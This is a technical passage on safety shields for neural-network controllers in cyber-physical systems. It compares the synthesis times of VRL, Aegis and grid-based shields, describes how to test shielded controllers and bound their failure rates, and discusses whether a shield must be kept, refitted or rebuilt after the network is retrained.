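For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues varied both the number of cells and the number of sample points per dimension of each cell:

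| Points per dimension | 900,000 cells | 3.6 million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 min 50 s | 16 min 49 s |
| 4 | 2 min 14 s | 19 min 0 s |
| 8 | 4 min 2 s | 27 min 21 s |
| 16 | 11 min 3 s | 56 min 32 s |

To within about 4%, these times equal a fixed time plus a set time for each sample point in a cell. On the coarser grid, the fixed time is about 100 seconds and each point adds 2.2 seconds. On the finer grid, the fixed time is about 970 seconds and each point adds 9.5 seconds. Sampling 16 points per dimension gives 256 points per cell. The time per point rises about fourfold from the coarser grid to the finer one, in line with the number of cells, but the fixed time rises almost tenfold. Most of the fixed time is probably spent solving the game, where a finer grid has more cells to check in each pass and may also need more passes.

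Using more sample points adds little to the synthesis time for the ball, at least up to four per dimension. Going from two points per dimension to four added only 13% on its finer grid. The increase is larger for systems with more variables, because n points per dimension means nᵏ points in a cell with k dimensions. The longest times in the study are for an industrial oil pump, the system with the most dimensions. Going from two points to four increased its synthesis time from 32 minutes to 5 hours 23 minutes, a factor of ten.

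Random outcomes also multiply synthesis time, because each sample point has to be simulated repeatedly. When Brorholt and colleagues tested Uppaal Coshy, they simulated each point once for the ball but 20 times for the voltage converter. The converter's grid had less than a tenth as many cells, yet its shield took 1,430 seconds to synthesise, compared with 218 seconds for the ball's. This is about 70 times as long per cell, though the converter's simulations may also have been slower.

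Better coordinates shorten synthesis by reducing the number of grid cells. For a satellite that must steer around obstacles, Brorholt and colleagues used angle and radius as coordinates, which cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and synthesis time from 161 seconds to 10.

In a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, refining the grid increases the work faster than the number of points, because the solver must also take shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. With three variables, halving the spacing gives eight times as many points and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work. Weekly and Bayen measured a rise from 8.9 to 102 milliseconds, a factor of about 11, when they went from 51 to 101 points per variable.

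### Does a larger network slow synthesis down?

Shi and colleagues report that VRL's synthesis time grows sharply with network size, while Aegis's stays fairly stable. They suggest that VRL's slowdown is "likely" due to constraint solving. This does not fit how VRL works, because the conditions its solver must satisfy do not include the network. A larger network could make the proof harder only if VRL derived from it a program that was harder to prove.

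The evidence for the slowdown is also weak. Shi and colleagues sort the networks into three groups, with 0.4, 0.7 and 7 million neurons. (These figures probably count weights, since three equal, fully connected layers totalling seven million neurons would have trillions of weights.) The groups contain different systems, so any difference between the groups may come from the systems rather than the size of the networks. Of the eight systems in the main comparison, only the quadcopter has a network of the smallest size, and both methods were quickest on it. The four-car platoon has one of the largest networks, but VRL finished it sooner than any of the three systems with medium-sized networks. The two pendulums have networks of equal size, yet Aegis took 85 seconds for one and 254 for the other, which has a longer rod.

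Only the cart-pole appears with networks of two sizes:

| Cart-pole network | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 million | 395 s | 118 s |
| 7 million | 503 s | 222 s |

Here Aegis took 104 seconds longer, an increase of 88%, and VRL took 108 seconds longer, an increase of 27%. The extra seconds may be similar because they come from running the network, which VRL does to obtain target actions and Aegis does to test thresholds, but a single pair of networks is too little evidence to be sure.

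VRL queries the network for its action at every safe state that a trial program visits. Zhu and colleagues identify these queries as the main reason synthesis takes time in their seven simplest systems. VRL tries two sets of coefficients per update, so if it ran each set ten times for 5,000 steps, one update would take up to 100,000 queries.

Even so, network size seems to have a modest effect. A tenfold larger network would have increased VRL's cart-pole time by only 27% if query time were proportional to network size and queries had made up about 3% of the original time. Queries may instead have taken a larger share, with the time per query growing more slowly than the network because calling a small network involves a fixed overhead. When Zhu and colleagues used networks roughly 20 times as large in altered environments, VRL produced pendulum and cart-pole shields with one branch each,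 and did so faster than in the main experiment. For these systems, the number of branches appears to matter more than network size. The time needed to synthesise a grid shield does not depend on network size.

### Timing one's own synthesis

An engineer who wants to know how long a shield will take on a new system will learn more from a short trial on the intended machine than from any published figure. The trial should record each stage separately, because the stages grow with different things:

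- For VRL, these are the fitting of each program, with the number of network queries, each proof attempt, with the size of the box and the result, and the check that the invariants cover every initial state.
- For Aegis, they are the estimation of the model, each computation of the admissible set, each adjustment of the controller, and each threshold trial.
- For a grid, they are the search for reachable cells, the passes of the fixed-point procedure, and any compression of the finished shield. For the bouncing ball in Uppaal Coshy, compression took 53 seconds on top of the 218 for synthesis.

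The total synthesis time should include failed attempts. If an engineer tried the pendulum at degree two, reached the two-hour limit and then succeeded at degree four, the whole process would have taken more than two hours, although the table lists only 22.6 seconds. Grid methods can also require repeated attempts. When Brorholt and colleagues used guaranteed reachability for the ball, a 24.5-hour run classified the initial state as unsafe. They obtained a shield only after reducing the time step and running the synthesis for another 41 hours.

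Synthesis also includes the time people spend on tuning, which published times usually omit. For example, the 1.3 seconds for the ball's shield in energy coordinates does not include the work of finding those coordinates. A log should therefore list every template, degree, cell size and set of coordinates the engineer tried, including those that failed.

It also helps to fix a time limit in advance and to report it along with the peak memory of each run. Cano and colleagues, for example, set and report a limit of 60 seconds. Averaging only the successful runs can be misleading. If eight runs finish in five minutes each and two reach a two-hour limit, the successful runs average five minutes, but the average wait across all ten is 28 minutes.

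VRL and Aegis both make random choices during synthesis, so one run is not enough to measure how long it takes. Shi and colleagues used ten runs per system, which is reasonable when each takes minutes. The slowest run is worth reporting alongside the median, particularly if a machine has to stand idle until its shield is ready.

Each run should take place under the same conditions. Weekly and Bayen started a run only when the computer and graphics card were idle. For their accuracy tests, they forced the library they were comparing against to use 64-bit arithmetic. Its default 32-bit arithmetic would have made it look about ten times faster than it was at the same precision. For another program, they left out compilation time. This is sensible for a calculation that repeats many times a second, but an engineer who synthesises a shield only once should include compilation time.

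## Testing a shielded controller

To test a shield fairly, engineers run the system with and without it from the same initial states and under the same random disturbances, so that any difference between the runs comes from the shield. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) uses this design. Before accepting a shield, an engineer needs to know how many violations remain, how often the shield intervenes, how much computing time it adds, and how well the system still does its job.

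Zhu and colleagues measured all four for VRL by simulating each system for 1,000 runs of 5,000 time steps. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system takes to reach a steady state.

| System | Failures without shield | Interventions | Added running time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
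| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

### Violations

Shi and colleagues found violations in all eight of their systems when the network ran alone. The count ranged from 7 runs in 1,000 for the four-car platoon to 182 for the quadcopter, with an average of 79. They found none when the network ran with either a VRL or an Aegis shield.

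The number of failures without the shield matters as much as the zero failures with it. On seven of Zhu and colleagues' 15 systems, including the DC motor, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The shield did no harm in those runs, but its fallback controller was never tested. Even a low failure rate without the shield makes the comparison informative. If the platoon's shield had done nothing and each run had a 0.7% chance of failing, only about one in 1,100 batches of 1,000 runs would have been free of violations.

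The possible causes of a violation with the shield on depend on the kind of shield. For VRL or a proved grid shield, the induction rules out violations in the model, so the cause must be a mistake in the proof or the program, a difference between the model and the system under test, or a run that began outside the initial set. The engineer should look for the step at which the state first left φ, which usually comes before the violation itself. If the shield passed the network's action at that step, its prediction was probably wrong. If the fallback controller was acting, the proof does not hold for the system. An Aegis shield can allow a violation without any of these causes, because its proof does not cover the network's actions and its threshold may be too high.

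Ordinary runs seldom reach the edge of φ, so a harsher test is worth adding. The engineer can start the system just inside the edge, propose the most extreme actions the machine allows, and check that the next state still lies in φ. If a grid shield was made by sampling, the engineer can also test its transition table directly. Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the bouncing ball, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the table listed the resulting cell. With three sample points per dimension, the table listed it more than 99% of the time. Up to one transition in 100 could still be missing, and most such gaps would never cause a violation a tester could see.

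### Interventions

In Shi and colleagues' tests, VRL's shields intervened an average of 473 times over 1,000 runs, and Aegis's shields 313 times. Both intervened in fewer than one time step in 10,000. (A summary in the paper gives 384 for Aegis, but the eight results average 313.) One cart-pole accounts for 63% of the difference, with 1,941 interventions for VRL and 1,133 for Aegis. On the four-car platoon, the counts were almost equal, at 18 for VRL and 17 for Aegis.

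A low intervention count is good only if the interventions the shield avoids are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues report that the share of necessary interventions, those that prevented a violation, was 10.2% higher for Aegis than for VRL. To classify an intervention, a tester has to return the simulator to the same state and let the network's action through. The definition doesn't specify whether the shield stays on after that action. If it is off, a violation hundreds of steps later can make the intervention count as necessary. If it is on, it will usually prevent the later violation, and far fewer interventions will count as necessary. Anyone who reports this share should therefore state whether the shield stayed on.

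High intervention counts have different causes. On Zhu and colleagues' oscillator, a switched system with a filter rather than the Duffing oscillator, the shield intervened 93,703 times, or in about 1.9% of all time steps. The network often drove the system back and forth across the safety limit. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, while the other 24,000 or so blocked harmless actions. They attribute the unnecessary interventions to the step that fits the program to the network, which heavily penalises unsafe states. When a network makes many unsafe decisions, the penalty outweighs the reward for imitation, and the resulting program resembles the network less.

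In the eight-car platoon, the shield intervened 1,080 times, although only 40 runs had failed without it. After each correction, the network proposed another unsafe action at the next time step, until the system reached a region that the network could handle. Zhu and colleagues report that every state in which the shield intervened was unsafe, so the high count reflects a fault in the network rather than an overcautious shield.

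Grouping consecutive interventions in the log makes it easier to tell a network fault from an overly strict shield. A long unbroken series suggests that the network has a persistent fault in that region of the state space. Isolated interventions in states from which the network would have recovered suggest that the shield's invariant or threshold is too tight.

Even a correct count of shield interventions is a poor measure of a controller's quality. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained a network to steer a simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal. When they made the vehicle lighter or its engine stronger, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before, or more often. A fixed limit on interventions would have needlessly rejected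 some of these controllers.

### Running cost

VRL's shields added between 2% and 21% to the running time of Zhu and colleagues' systems, with a median of 5.2%. Shi and colleagues report that VRL's shields added 2.76 seconds on average, about 2.2 times the 1.28 seconds added by Aegis's. Aegis also needed less extra memory, 0.85 megabytes compared with VRL's 3.34. Shi and colleagues' times can't be compared with the earlier percentages because they are given in total seconds, not as a share of running time.

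Zhu and colleagues attribute the oscillator's 21% overhead to its many interventions, but these seem unlikely to be the main cause. The shield intervened at only 1.9% of time steps, so each intervention would have had to take as long as about 11 ordinary steps, yet an intervention only applies a linear formula. A more likely cause is the certificate, which the shield evaluates at every step and which, with 18 variables, can have 7,315 terms. The eight-car platoon's certificate can have about two-thirds as many terms, but the platoon's network is about six times the size of the oscillator's, so the shield accounts for a smaller share of the total computation.

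Average overhead can also hide late actions, which are more dangerous. If a controller with 0.01-second time steps sometimes takes 0.015 seconds to choose an action, the machine holds the old action for longer than the dynamics model assumes. The test should therefore record the slowest step on the computer that will control the machine. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) includes delay in the proof itself. Its model of a car in a single highway lane lets the reaction time vary, provided it stays below T seconds, so an engineer can compare the slowest measured reaction with T.

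### Performance

On all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, the shielded network reached a steady state sooner than the fallback controller alone. The fallback controller took 2% longer for the DC motor and 3.5 times as long for the self-driving car. This is a good reason to keep the network, but the comparison does not measure how much the shield slows the network down, because Zhu and colleagues give no figure for the network alone.

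Shi and colleagues mainly compare the network alone, which took 13.3 steps on average, with the fallback controller alone, which took 25.1. They also report 23.6 steps for the shielded network, so by this measure the shield removed most of the network's advantage over the fallback controller.

This effect is surprisingly large for a shield that intervenes about once every three runs. If both averages describe the same runs, each intervention delayed the system by about 33 steps, which is longer than the fallback controller needs to settle it from the start. Shi and colleagues may have measured settling on runs with unusually many interventions. Zhu and colleagues' shielded cart-pole took 681 steps, so the two groups must have counted steps differently or used very different systems.

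The number of steps taken to reach a steady state is a suitable measure for a pendulum, but a vehicle can reach a steady state by stopping in front of an obstacle and staying there. Stolz and colleagues therefore recommend combining the reward with a task-specific measure, such as how often the vehicle reaches its goal. They warn that a network can earn a high reward in unintended ways.

Performance also depends on when engineers add the shield. In Brorholt and colleagues' car-following system, a controller trained with the shield active had a driving penalty 39% lower than one shielded only after training.

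### When the model is wrong

A shield can pass all of these tests in a simulator that uses the same equations as the proof and still fail on the machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. The most direct way to check the model is to log its prediction error (the measured next state minus the predicted one) at every time step. If the proof allows for a disturbance of at most d in the rate of change, each error should be no larger than d times the length of the step.

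Software can make this comparison while the machine runs. ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives runtime checks, called monitors, from a safety proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes controller monitors, which check the chosen action much as a shield does, from model monitors, which check whether the observed motion fits the equations. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends model monitors to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. Model monitors detect a departure from the equations at the earliest possible point, when a fallback controller may still be able to recover.

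The pattern of the prediction errors helps to identify their source. Errors from dividing time into steps tend to keep the same sign while the machine accelerates in one direction. For example, a pendulum one metre long with its mass at the tip, leaning at 20° with no push from the controller, accelerates under gravity at about 3.4 radians per second squared. Euler's method ignores this acceleration when it updates the angle, so with steps of 0.01 seconds the rod falls about 0.01° further per step than predicted. Halving the step reduces this error per step to a quarter. Zhu and colleagues mention using the more precise Runge–Kutta methods for highly nonlinear systems.

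The machine may also cross a limit and return between two time steps, which only a log recorded at a higher rate than the controller runs will show. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* that controllers designed in continuous time can be unsafe on hardware that acts at intervals. They instead design the controller from an approximate discrete-time model.

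Linearisation errors are close to zero near the point where the engineer linearised the model, and they grow faster than the distance from it. An average over a long run can hide this, as with Aegis's estimated models. Plotting the errors against the state, with many runs from the corners of the initial set, shows the pattern. Stolz and colleagues' shield uses a linear approximation of its safety constraints and tightens each constraint by a margin that covers the approximation error.

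Sensor noise produces scattered errors that often alternate in sign, because a reading that is too high makes one prediction error too large and the next too small. Near the edge of φ, noise can also make control switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback controller. To account for the noise, the shield must check every state compatible with the reading. In the earlier example, a car at distance 8 from the wall can stop only if its speed is at most 4. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, the shield must treat any reading above 3.5 as unsafe. Without this margin, it would treat a car as safe when its speed reads 3.9 but is really 4.4.

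If the disturbance has been underestimated, some errors will exceed the bound used in the proof, often in bursts, such as when a gust of wind lasts for many steps. Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate tight bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data from the running system, but a normal distribution has no maximum. If the bound is set at four standard deviations, about one step in 16,000 exceeds it. If the steps are also independent, about 27% of runs of 5,000 steps contain at least one such disturbance. A single one need not cause a failure, but the proof's induction no longer holds once it occurs.

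A good test therefore includes disturbances beyond the bound. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* describes a shield whose safety estimate was trained with disturbances of up to 0.15. The paper reports that the shield increased the number of successful runs by an average of 6.4% at 0.15 and 7.9% at 0.20. The shield still helped beyond its training range, but it fell short of its target of 99% success. The paper suggests that this was because the network visited states unlike those in the training data.

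Some errors come from a wrong constant and persist for the whole run. Stolz and colleagues' shield requires the distance to each obstacle to exceed the braking distance, mv²/2F, where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. They designed the shield for m = 1 and F = 2, then changed the vehicle without updating the shield. Collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. At F = 0.5, the real braking distance is four times what the shield assumes. Overestimating the braking distance made the shield more cautious than necessary but not unsafe, so a count of violations would not reveal this kind of error. Correcting the constants stopped the collisions at every setting.

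A wrong model can also make the shield act at the wrong moment. In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), the model predicted that a safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the real score stayed close to 1. An error in the opposite direction would have made the shield miss a real danger. An engineer can check a VRL shield for both kinds of error by logging the certificate's value at both the predicted state and the measured state.

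When engineers learn the model from data, a robust shield accounts for a range of possible models instead of relying on the best estimate. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses intervals of transition probabilities that account for error from both the coarse grid and the limited data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. With small and moderate samples, shields built on best estimates often missed their safety target, while those built on intervals met it. The robust shields were overcautious when data were scarce, and with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the target.

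Those shields are probabilistic, but deterministic ones face the same trade-off, because a wider disturbance bound makes φ smaller. Stolz and colleagues conclude that practical bounds must be tight and so cannot cover a large change in the system.

The simulator can be wrong too. Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator supplied with a public highway-driving case study did not match its written specification. They also searched two networks trained in that simulator for every situation in which the network's action breaks the rule they had proved safe, and found many. Such a search can find unsafe actions in situations that the simulator never produces.

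### How much zero violations can show

Suppose that each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so zero violations in 1,000 runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% per run. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time. The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for their transition probabilities and which also handles tests with failures. One violation in 1,000 runs would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%.

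Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. If none of the ten repetitions had a violation, the bound for each system falls to about 0.03%. But if each repetition used a newly synthesised shield, that bound applies to the average shield the method produces, and the bound for any single shield is still 0.3%.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on how long the machine operates. Each of Zhu and colleagues' runs lasted 50 seconds. If every 50 seconds of operation carried a 0.3% risk of a violation, an hour would carry a risk of about 19%. The real risk is probably much lower, since a system that has settled is usually safer than one starting from a random state, but the test alone can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million per run would take about three million runs without a violation, or nearly five years of simulated operation.

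The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, including the choice of initial states, the disturbances and the network. A state that causes a failure but comes up once in 100,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in 1,000. A proof covers every state in φ, including this one, and every sequence of actions the network might propose, but it holds only for the model. Runs on the real machine can expose errors in the model that no proof would reveal, although there are usually far too few runs to give a tight bound.

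## When the network is retrained: keep, refit or rebuild the shield

Retraining gives the network new weights but leaves the machine, the dynamics model and the safety rule as they were. The shield needs work only if some part of it, or of its safety proof, depends on the network's weights or behaviour. An engineer can check this by replacing the network in the proof with a source of arbitrary actions. If every step still holds, the old shield also protects the new network; otherwise, the failed step shows which part needs renewing.

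Sometimes part of the shield depends on the network but the safety proof does not. The retrained network is then still safe, although the shield may interrupt it more often than it interrupted the old one. Test results always depend on the network, so a retrained network needs new tests even when the shield can stay unchanged.

### Shields to keep

A grid shield passes this check because its synthesis uses the dynamics model, the safety rule and the grid, but not the network. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues let the learned controller in their guarantee be any rule that picks an action from the whole history of states, and they note that "learned" is a placeholder for any unverified controller. This definition covers a network whose weights change during a run, so an engineer could swap networks while the machine is moving without losing the guarantee.

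Rebuilding such a shield after retraining would produce the same shield, because there is only one maximally permissive set of allowed actions for a given model, rule and grid. If the shield interrupts the new network too often, the engineer can try a finer grid, better coordinates or a tighter disturbance bound.

The rule that picks the replacement action may depend on the network, however. In their car-following system, Brorholt and colleagues tried a rule that picks the permitted action the trained controller rates highest. Compared with random replacement, it raised the driving cost by 1.1% and the number of interventions by 7.8%. After retraining, a rule tuned to the old controller may pick poorly, but safety does not depend on the rule because it can pick only permitted actions.

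In VRL, the network supplies target actions for fitting the fallback program, but the certificate conditions do not involve the network. The proof therefore remains valid after retraining, and safety requires no new computation. The shield may still intervene more often. Zhu and colleagues note that their method considers only the states a learned controller tries to explore, and they credit this for its ability to handle many state variables. As a result, φ is likely to suit the region where the old network operated, and a retrained network that operates elsewhere will reach the boundary of φ more often.

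*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how large this effect can be. The team trained more than 250 networks on Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. The team then shielded each of the five best networks. The shields prevented every collision, but they overrode 5.3% of one network's actions and 11.0% of another's. Retraining with only a new seed can therefore double or halve the number of interventions. The spread among ordinary networks may be wider, since these five were all strong performers.

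### Refitting the threshold in Aegis

Aegis fails the check only on its threshold λ, which Shi and colleagues choose by simulating the linear controller and the network together. The controller itself does not depend on the network. After retraining, an engineer can keep the linear model and the controller and repeat only the simulations that set λ, using the new network. The old threshold is a sensible first value to try.

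Shi and colleagues do not report separately how long it took to choose the threshold. Their full synthesis took 14 to 254 seconds on the eight systems, so a refit with a similar network on the same server should take less time than the full synthesis did.

In the same experiments, random thresholds let violations through, raised the average number of interventions from 313 to 642, and increased the added running time from 1.28 to 3.99 seconds. A threshold kept from an earlier network is not random, and it may still work well if the two networks behave alike. But because interventions and violations rose together, a high intervention count does not show that the old threshold is still safe.

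Until the new threshold is ready, the engineer can set λ to zero. The linear controller then makes every decision, whatever the network proposes, and the safety proof covers exactly this case for the linear model. The machine would settle more slowly, but perhaps not by much, because the linear controller alone was only slightly slower than the shielded network in Shi and colleagues' tests. A team that retrains often might prefer a threshold proved safe against every difference up to λ, as described earlier, because it would never need refitting.

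### Shields that switch off where the network is safe

In verification-guided shielding, Corsi, Amir and colleagues use a much larger amount of information about the network. They wanted to reduce running cost. Their shield checks actions against 1,000 logical formulas, and with the shield on at every step, an episode of Particle World took 31 to 40 times as long as with the network alone. Since the shield changes few actions, they switch it off wherever they can prove that the network needs no help:

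1. A sampling program called ε-ProVe divides the network's input space into regions and estimates which of them are safe, meaning that the network never chooses an unsafe action there.
2. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checks each region that looked safe. If it finds an input that leads to an unsafe action, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering step merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average, into a smaller number of larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
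4. At run time, the controller looks up the current input and calls the shield only if it lies in one of the unsafe regions.

Another step, which is optional, rewrites the list of unsafe regions as a compact logical formula. The researchers timed this step but left it out of their tests of runtime overhead because looking up the formula was slightly slower than searching the list.

The resulting map is valid only for the network that Marabou checked. If someone retrains the network and keeps the map, the shield may stay off in a region where the new network steers into a wall. The shield itself does not depend on the network, and the researchers synthesised it once for all five networks, in 2.69 seconds. They had to compute the map separately for each:

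| Network (seed) | Splitting | Verification | Clustering | Steps with shield on | Slowdown, full shield | Slowdown, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 252 s | 1.44 h | 12 s | 28.6% | 40.0× | 14.1× |
| 66 | 239 s | 2.01 h | 14 s | 32.4% | 32.5× | 13.1× |
| 239 | 458 s | 2.17 h | 121 s | 44.5% | 36.3× | 21.5× |
| 251 | 451 s | 2.26 h | 139 s | 37.6% | 31.1× | 13.2× |
| 258 | 485 s | 2.23 h | 249 s | 33.8% | 35.5× | 13.9× |

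The networks in the table from Corsi, Amir and colleagues differ only in their seed, as networks from repeated retraining would. Although the study was not designed to examine retraining, the table therefore gives a fair estimate of how long it takes to renew the shield with this method after each retraining. It takes about 1.5 to 2.4 hours on a cluster with 160 processors, nearly all of it for verification. During that time the engineer can leave the shield on everywhere, which is safe for any network but two to three times slower.

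Skipping the verification would reduce the wait to minutes but weaken the guarantee. The researchers did this for a second task, in which a robot navigates an unknown arena using local sensors, and relied on ε-ProVe's statistical estimates alone. The map's benefit varied widely between networks. One needed the shield in 1.3% of steps and another in 61.7%, so a retrained network may gain much less from a map than its predecessor did.

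These maps matter for speed, and the underlying shield remains valid without them. The dependence is stronger when there is no separate fallback controller and the proof is about the network itself. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a barrier certificate B that must satisfy

B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ c · B(x)

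in every safe state x. Here π is the network, f gives the next state, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Retraining changes π(x), so the old certificate proves nothing about the new network until someone has checked the inequality again. If the check fails, the new network has no guarantee at all, whereas a network behind a VRL or grid shield would merely face more interventions. Lv and colleagues repair such certificates by first adjusting the certificate alone, then the certificate and network together, and finally retraining the network in the affected region. This order would suit a retrained network too, but their experiments add new obstacles and so do not show how long it would take.

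### Updating the shield during training

A VRL shield stays safe after retraining, but it may no longer suit the network. The closest thing to a measurement of what it takes to restore the fit comes from Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. Their method, REVEL, renews the shield several times while the network is still training. It repeats three steps:

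1. Take a fallback program g with a proved invariant φ, and train a network to imitate g. The user writes the very first program by hand.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning with the shield on. The shield passes an action only if every next state that the worst-case model allows lies in φ.
3. Derive a new program and a new invariant from the improved network, and return to step 1.

Step 2 may change the network's weights thousands of times, but it leaves g and φ unchanged, so the safety proof covers every intermediate network. Step 3 is meant to improve performance. Anderson and colleagues argue that a shield that doesn't reflect what the network has learned can restrict it unnecessarily.

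The program g consists of several linear formulas, each for its own region of the state space. To update it, REVEL picks a region, cuts it in two with a plane and fits a new formula in each half. It starts from the existing formula and looks for a range around each coefficient such that every formula within those ranges is provably safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to bring the formula's output closer to the network's actions, returns them to their ranges if they have left, and computes new ranges around the result. If the new program is closer to the network than the best one so far, REVEL keeps it. VRL fits a program first and may then fail to prove it safe. REVEL avoids this by moving only through programs it has already proved safe, which requires a great many small proofs along the way.

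Anderson and colleagues synthesised five new shields in each training run. They give total times for a run, from which the last column follows:

| Task | Network updates | Shield updates | Average per new shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 1,097 s | 56 s | 11 s |
| Pendulum | 1,292 s | 113 s | 23 s |
| Mountain car | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 18 min |
| Road | 954 s | 9,401 s | 31 min |
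| Road in two dimensions, with noise | 935 s | 25,514 s | 85 min |
| Obstacle beside the path | 4,332 s | 27,818 s | 93 min |

The paper attributes the short times for cruise control and the pendulum to simple safety rules. On the other eight tasks, shield updates took 87% of the total time on average.

To see whether updating the shield was worth the time, they also trained networks under the original hand-written shield without ever changing it. REVEL performed better on four of the ten tasks, and much better on two of them, the mountain car and a noisy version of the road task. They claim no advantage on the other six. When the robot had to go around an obstacle, both versions avoided it, but the path under the unchanged shield bent sharply where the shield took over, while REVEL's path was smooth.

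The gain from renewing an existing VRL shield would probably be smaller, because that shield already suits an earlier version of the same network. The unchanged shield in this comparison was a cautious first attempt, not fitted to any network. REVEL's guarantee is also weaker than VRL's, since in these experiments it covers only a fixed number of time steps from any state in φ.

### Rebuilding a VRL shield

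No published experiment appears to measure re-synthesis after retraining alone. Such an experiment would keep the dynamics and the safety rule fixed, retrain the network, and record how many more interventions the old shield makes, how long a new shield takes to synthesise and how many interventions the new one saves. Zhu and colleagues report times of 239 to 581 seconds for producing a new shield, but they changed the environment and kept the network. REVEL does change the network in a fixed environment, but each new shield also becomes the starting point for the next network, so its times are for a different procedure. For VRL, the best available guide is the time the first synthesis took on the same system.

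VRL starts its search with all coefficients at zero. When rebuilding a shield, an engineer could instead start with the old program's coefficients, which should be closer to the final values if the old and new networks behave alike.

The engineer can also keep the old shield and add to it. The union of several invariants, each with its own program, is also an inductive invariant by VRL's soundness theorem. This holds whichever network guided the fitting, as long as the dynamics and the safety rule are the same. If the old shield often interrupts the new network in one part of the state space, the engineer can draw a box around those states, fit a program to the new network there and search for a certificate that is non-positive on the box. The box need not contain any initial states, because the old invariant already covers them. If the search succeeds, the shield gets one more branch and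 accepts a predicted state that lies in either invariant.

The extended shield accepts every action that the old one accepted and may accept others. It must also evaluate another polynomial whenever the predicted state lies outside the old invariant. This takes very little time for a pendulum but may matter for a system with many variables. After several retrainings, the engineer can safely delete old branches as long as the remaining invariants still contain every initial state. Zhu and colleagues do not test this use of their theorem, so its practical value is unknown.

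### Retraining under the shield

Developers can also fit the network to the shield by training it with the shield on. In the car-following system of Brorholt and colleagues, this gave a driving cost 39% lower than adding the shield after training, a far larger reduction than any replacement rule achieved.

Brorholt and colleagues explain that a controller trained without the shield may learn a strategy that conflicts with it. If the best unshielded strategy follows the car ahead at an unsafe distance, for example, the shield has to interrupt it repeatedly, and the result may be worse than a strategy designed for a safe distance from the start. A controller trained under the shield chooses only among permitted actions, so it learns the best strategy they allow. For the bouncing ball, this strategy was also simpler, and training converged faster because the controller never explored unsafe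 states.

They also tried to make unshielded controllers safe by training them with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for violations. Low penalties gave the lowest costs of all, but the controllers still committed violations. Higher penalties reduced the violations but did not guarantee safety.

A team that retrains a network already has a shield from the previous round and can switch it on from the first training step. The first time a network is trained, methods like VRL offer no such protection. Anderson and colleagues object that these methods produce a shield only after training, so they cannot protect the machine while the network learns. Having a shield during training matters most if the training takes place on a physical machine. On the pendulum, a standard learning algorithm without a shield broke the safety rule about 92 times per training run, and one designed for safe exploration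 broke it 9,906 times.

A shield that intervenes too often can slow learning. When the shield acts, the outcome does not depend on the action the network proposed, so it contains no information about how to improve the network. In REVEL's theoretical analysis, the error in the learning signal grows with the probability that the shield acts. An old shield that fits the new network badly may therefore slow its training, which is a reason to extend the shield before training ends.

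Training under a shield also makes the network depend on the shield. Blocked actions are never carried out, so the network can't learn what they lead to. If an engineer later installs a more permissive shield, the machine remains safe, but the network may choose poorly among the newly allowed actions. Some further training under the new shield would address this.

### Repairing the network

If most interventions are necessary, as they were in Zhu and colleagues' eight-car platoon, the problem is in the network, and a new shield would have to make the same interventions. Relatedly, Lv and colleagues argue that a shield has to intervene every time the machine passes a permanent obstacle, so a single repair may be less work in the long run.

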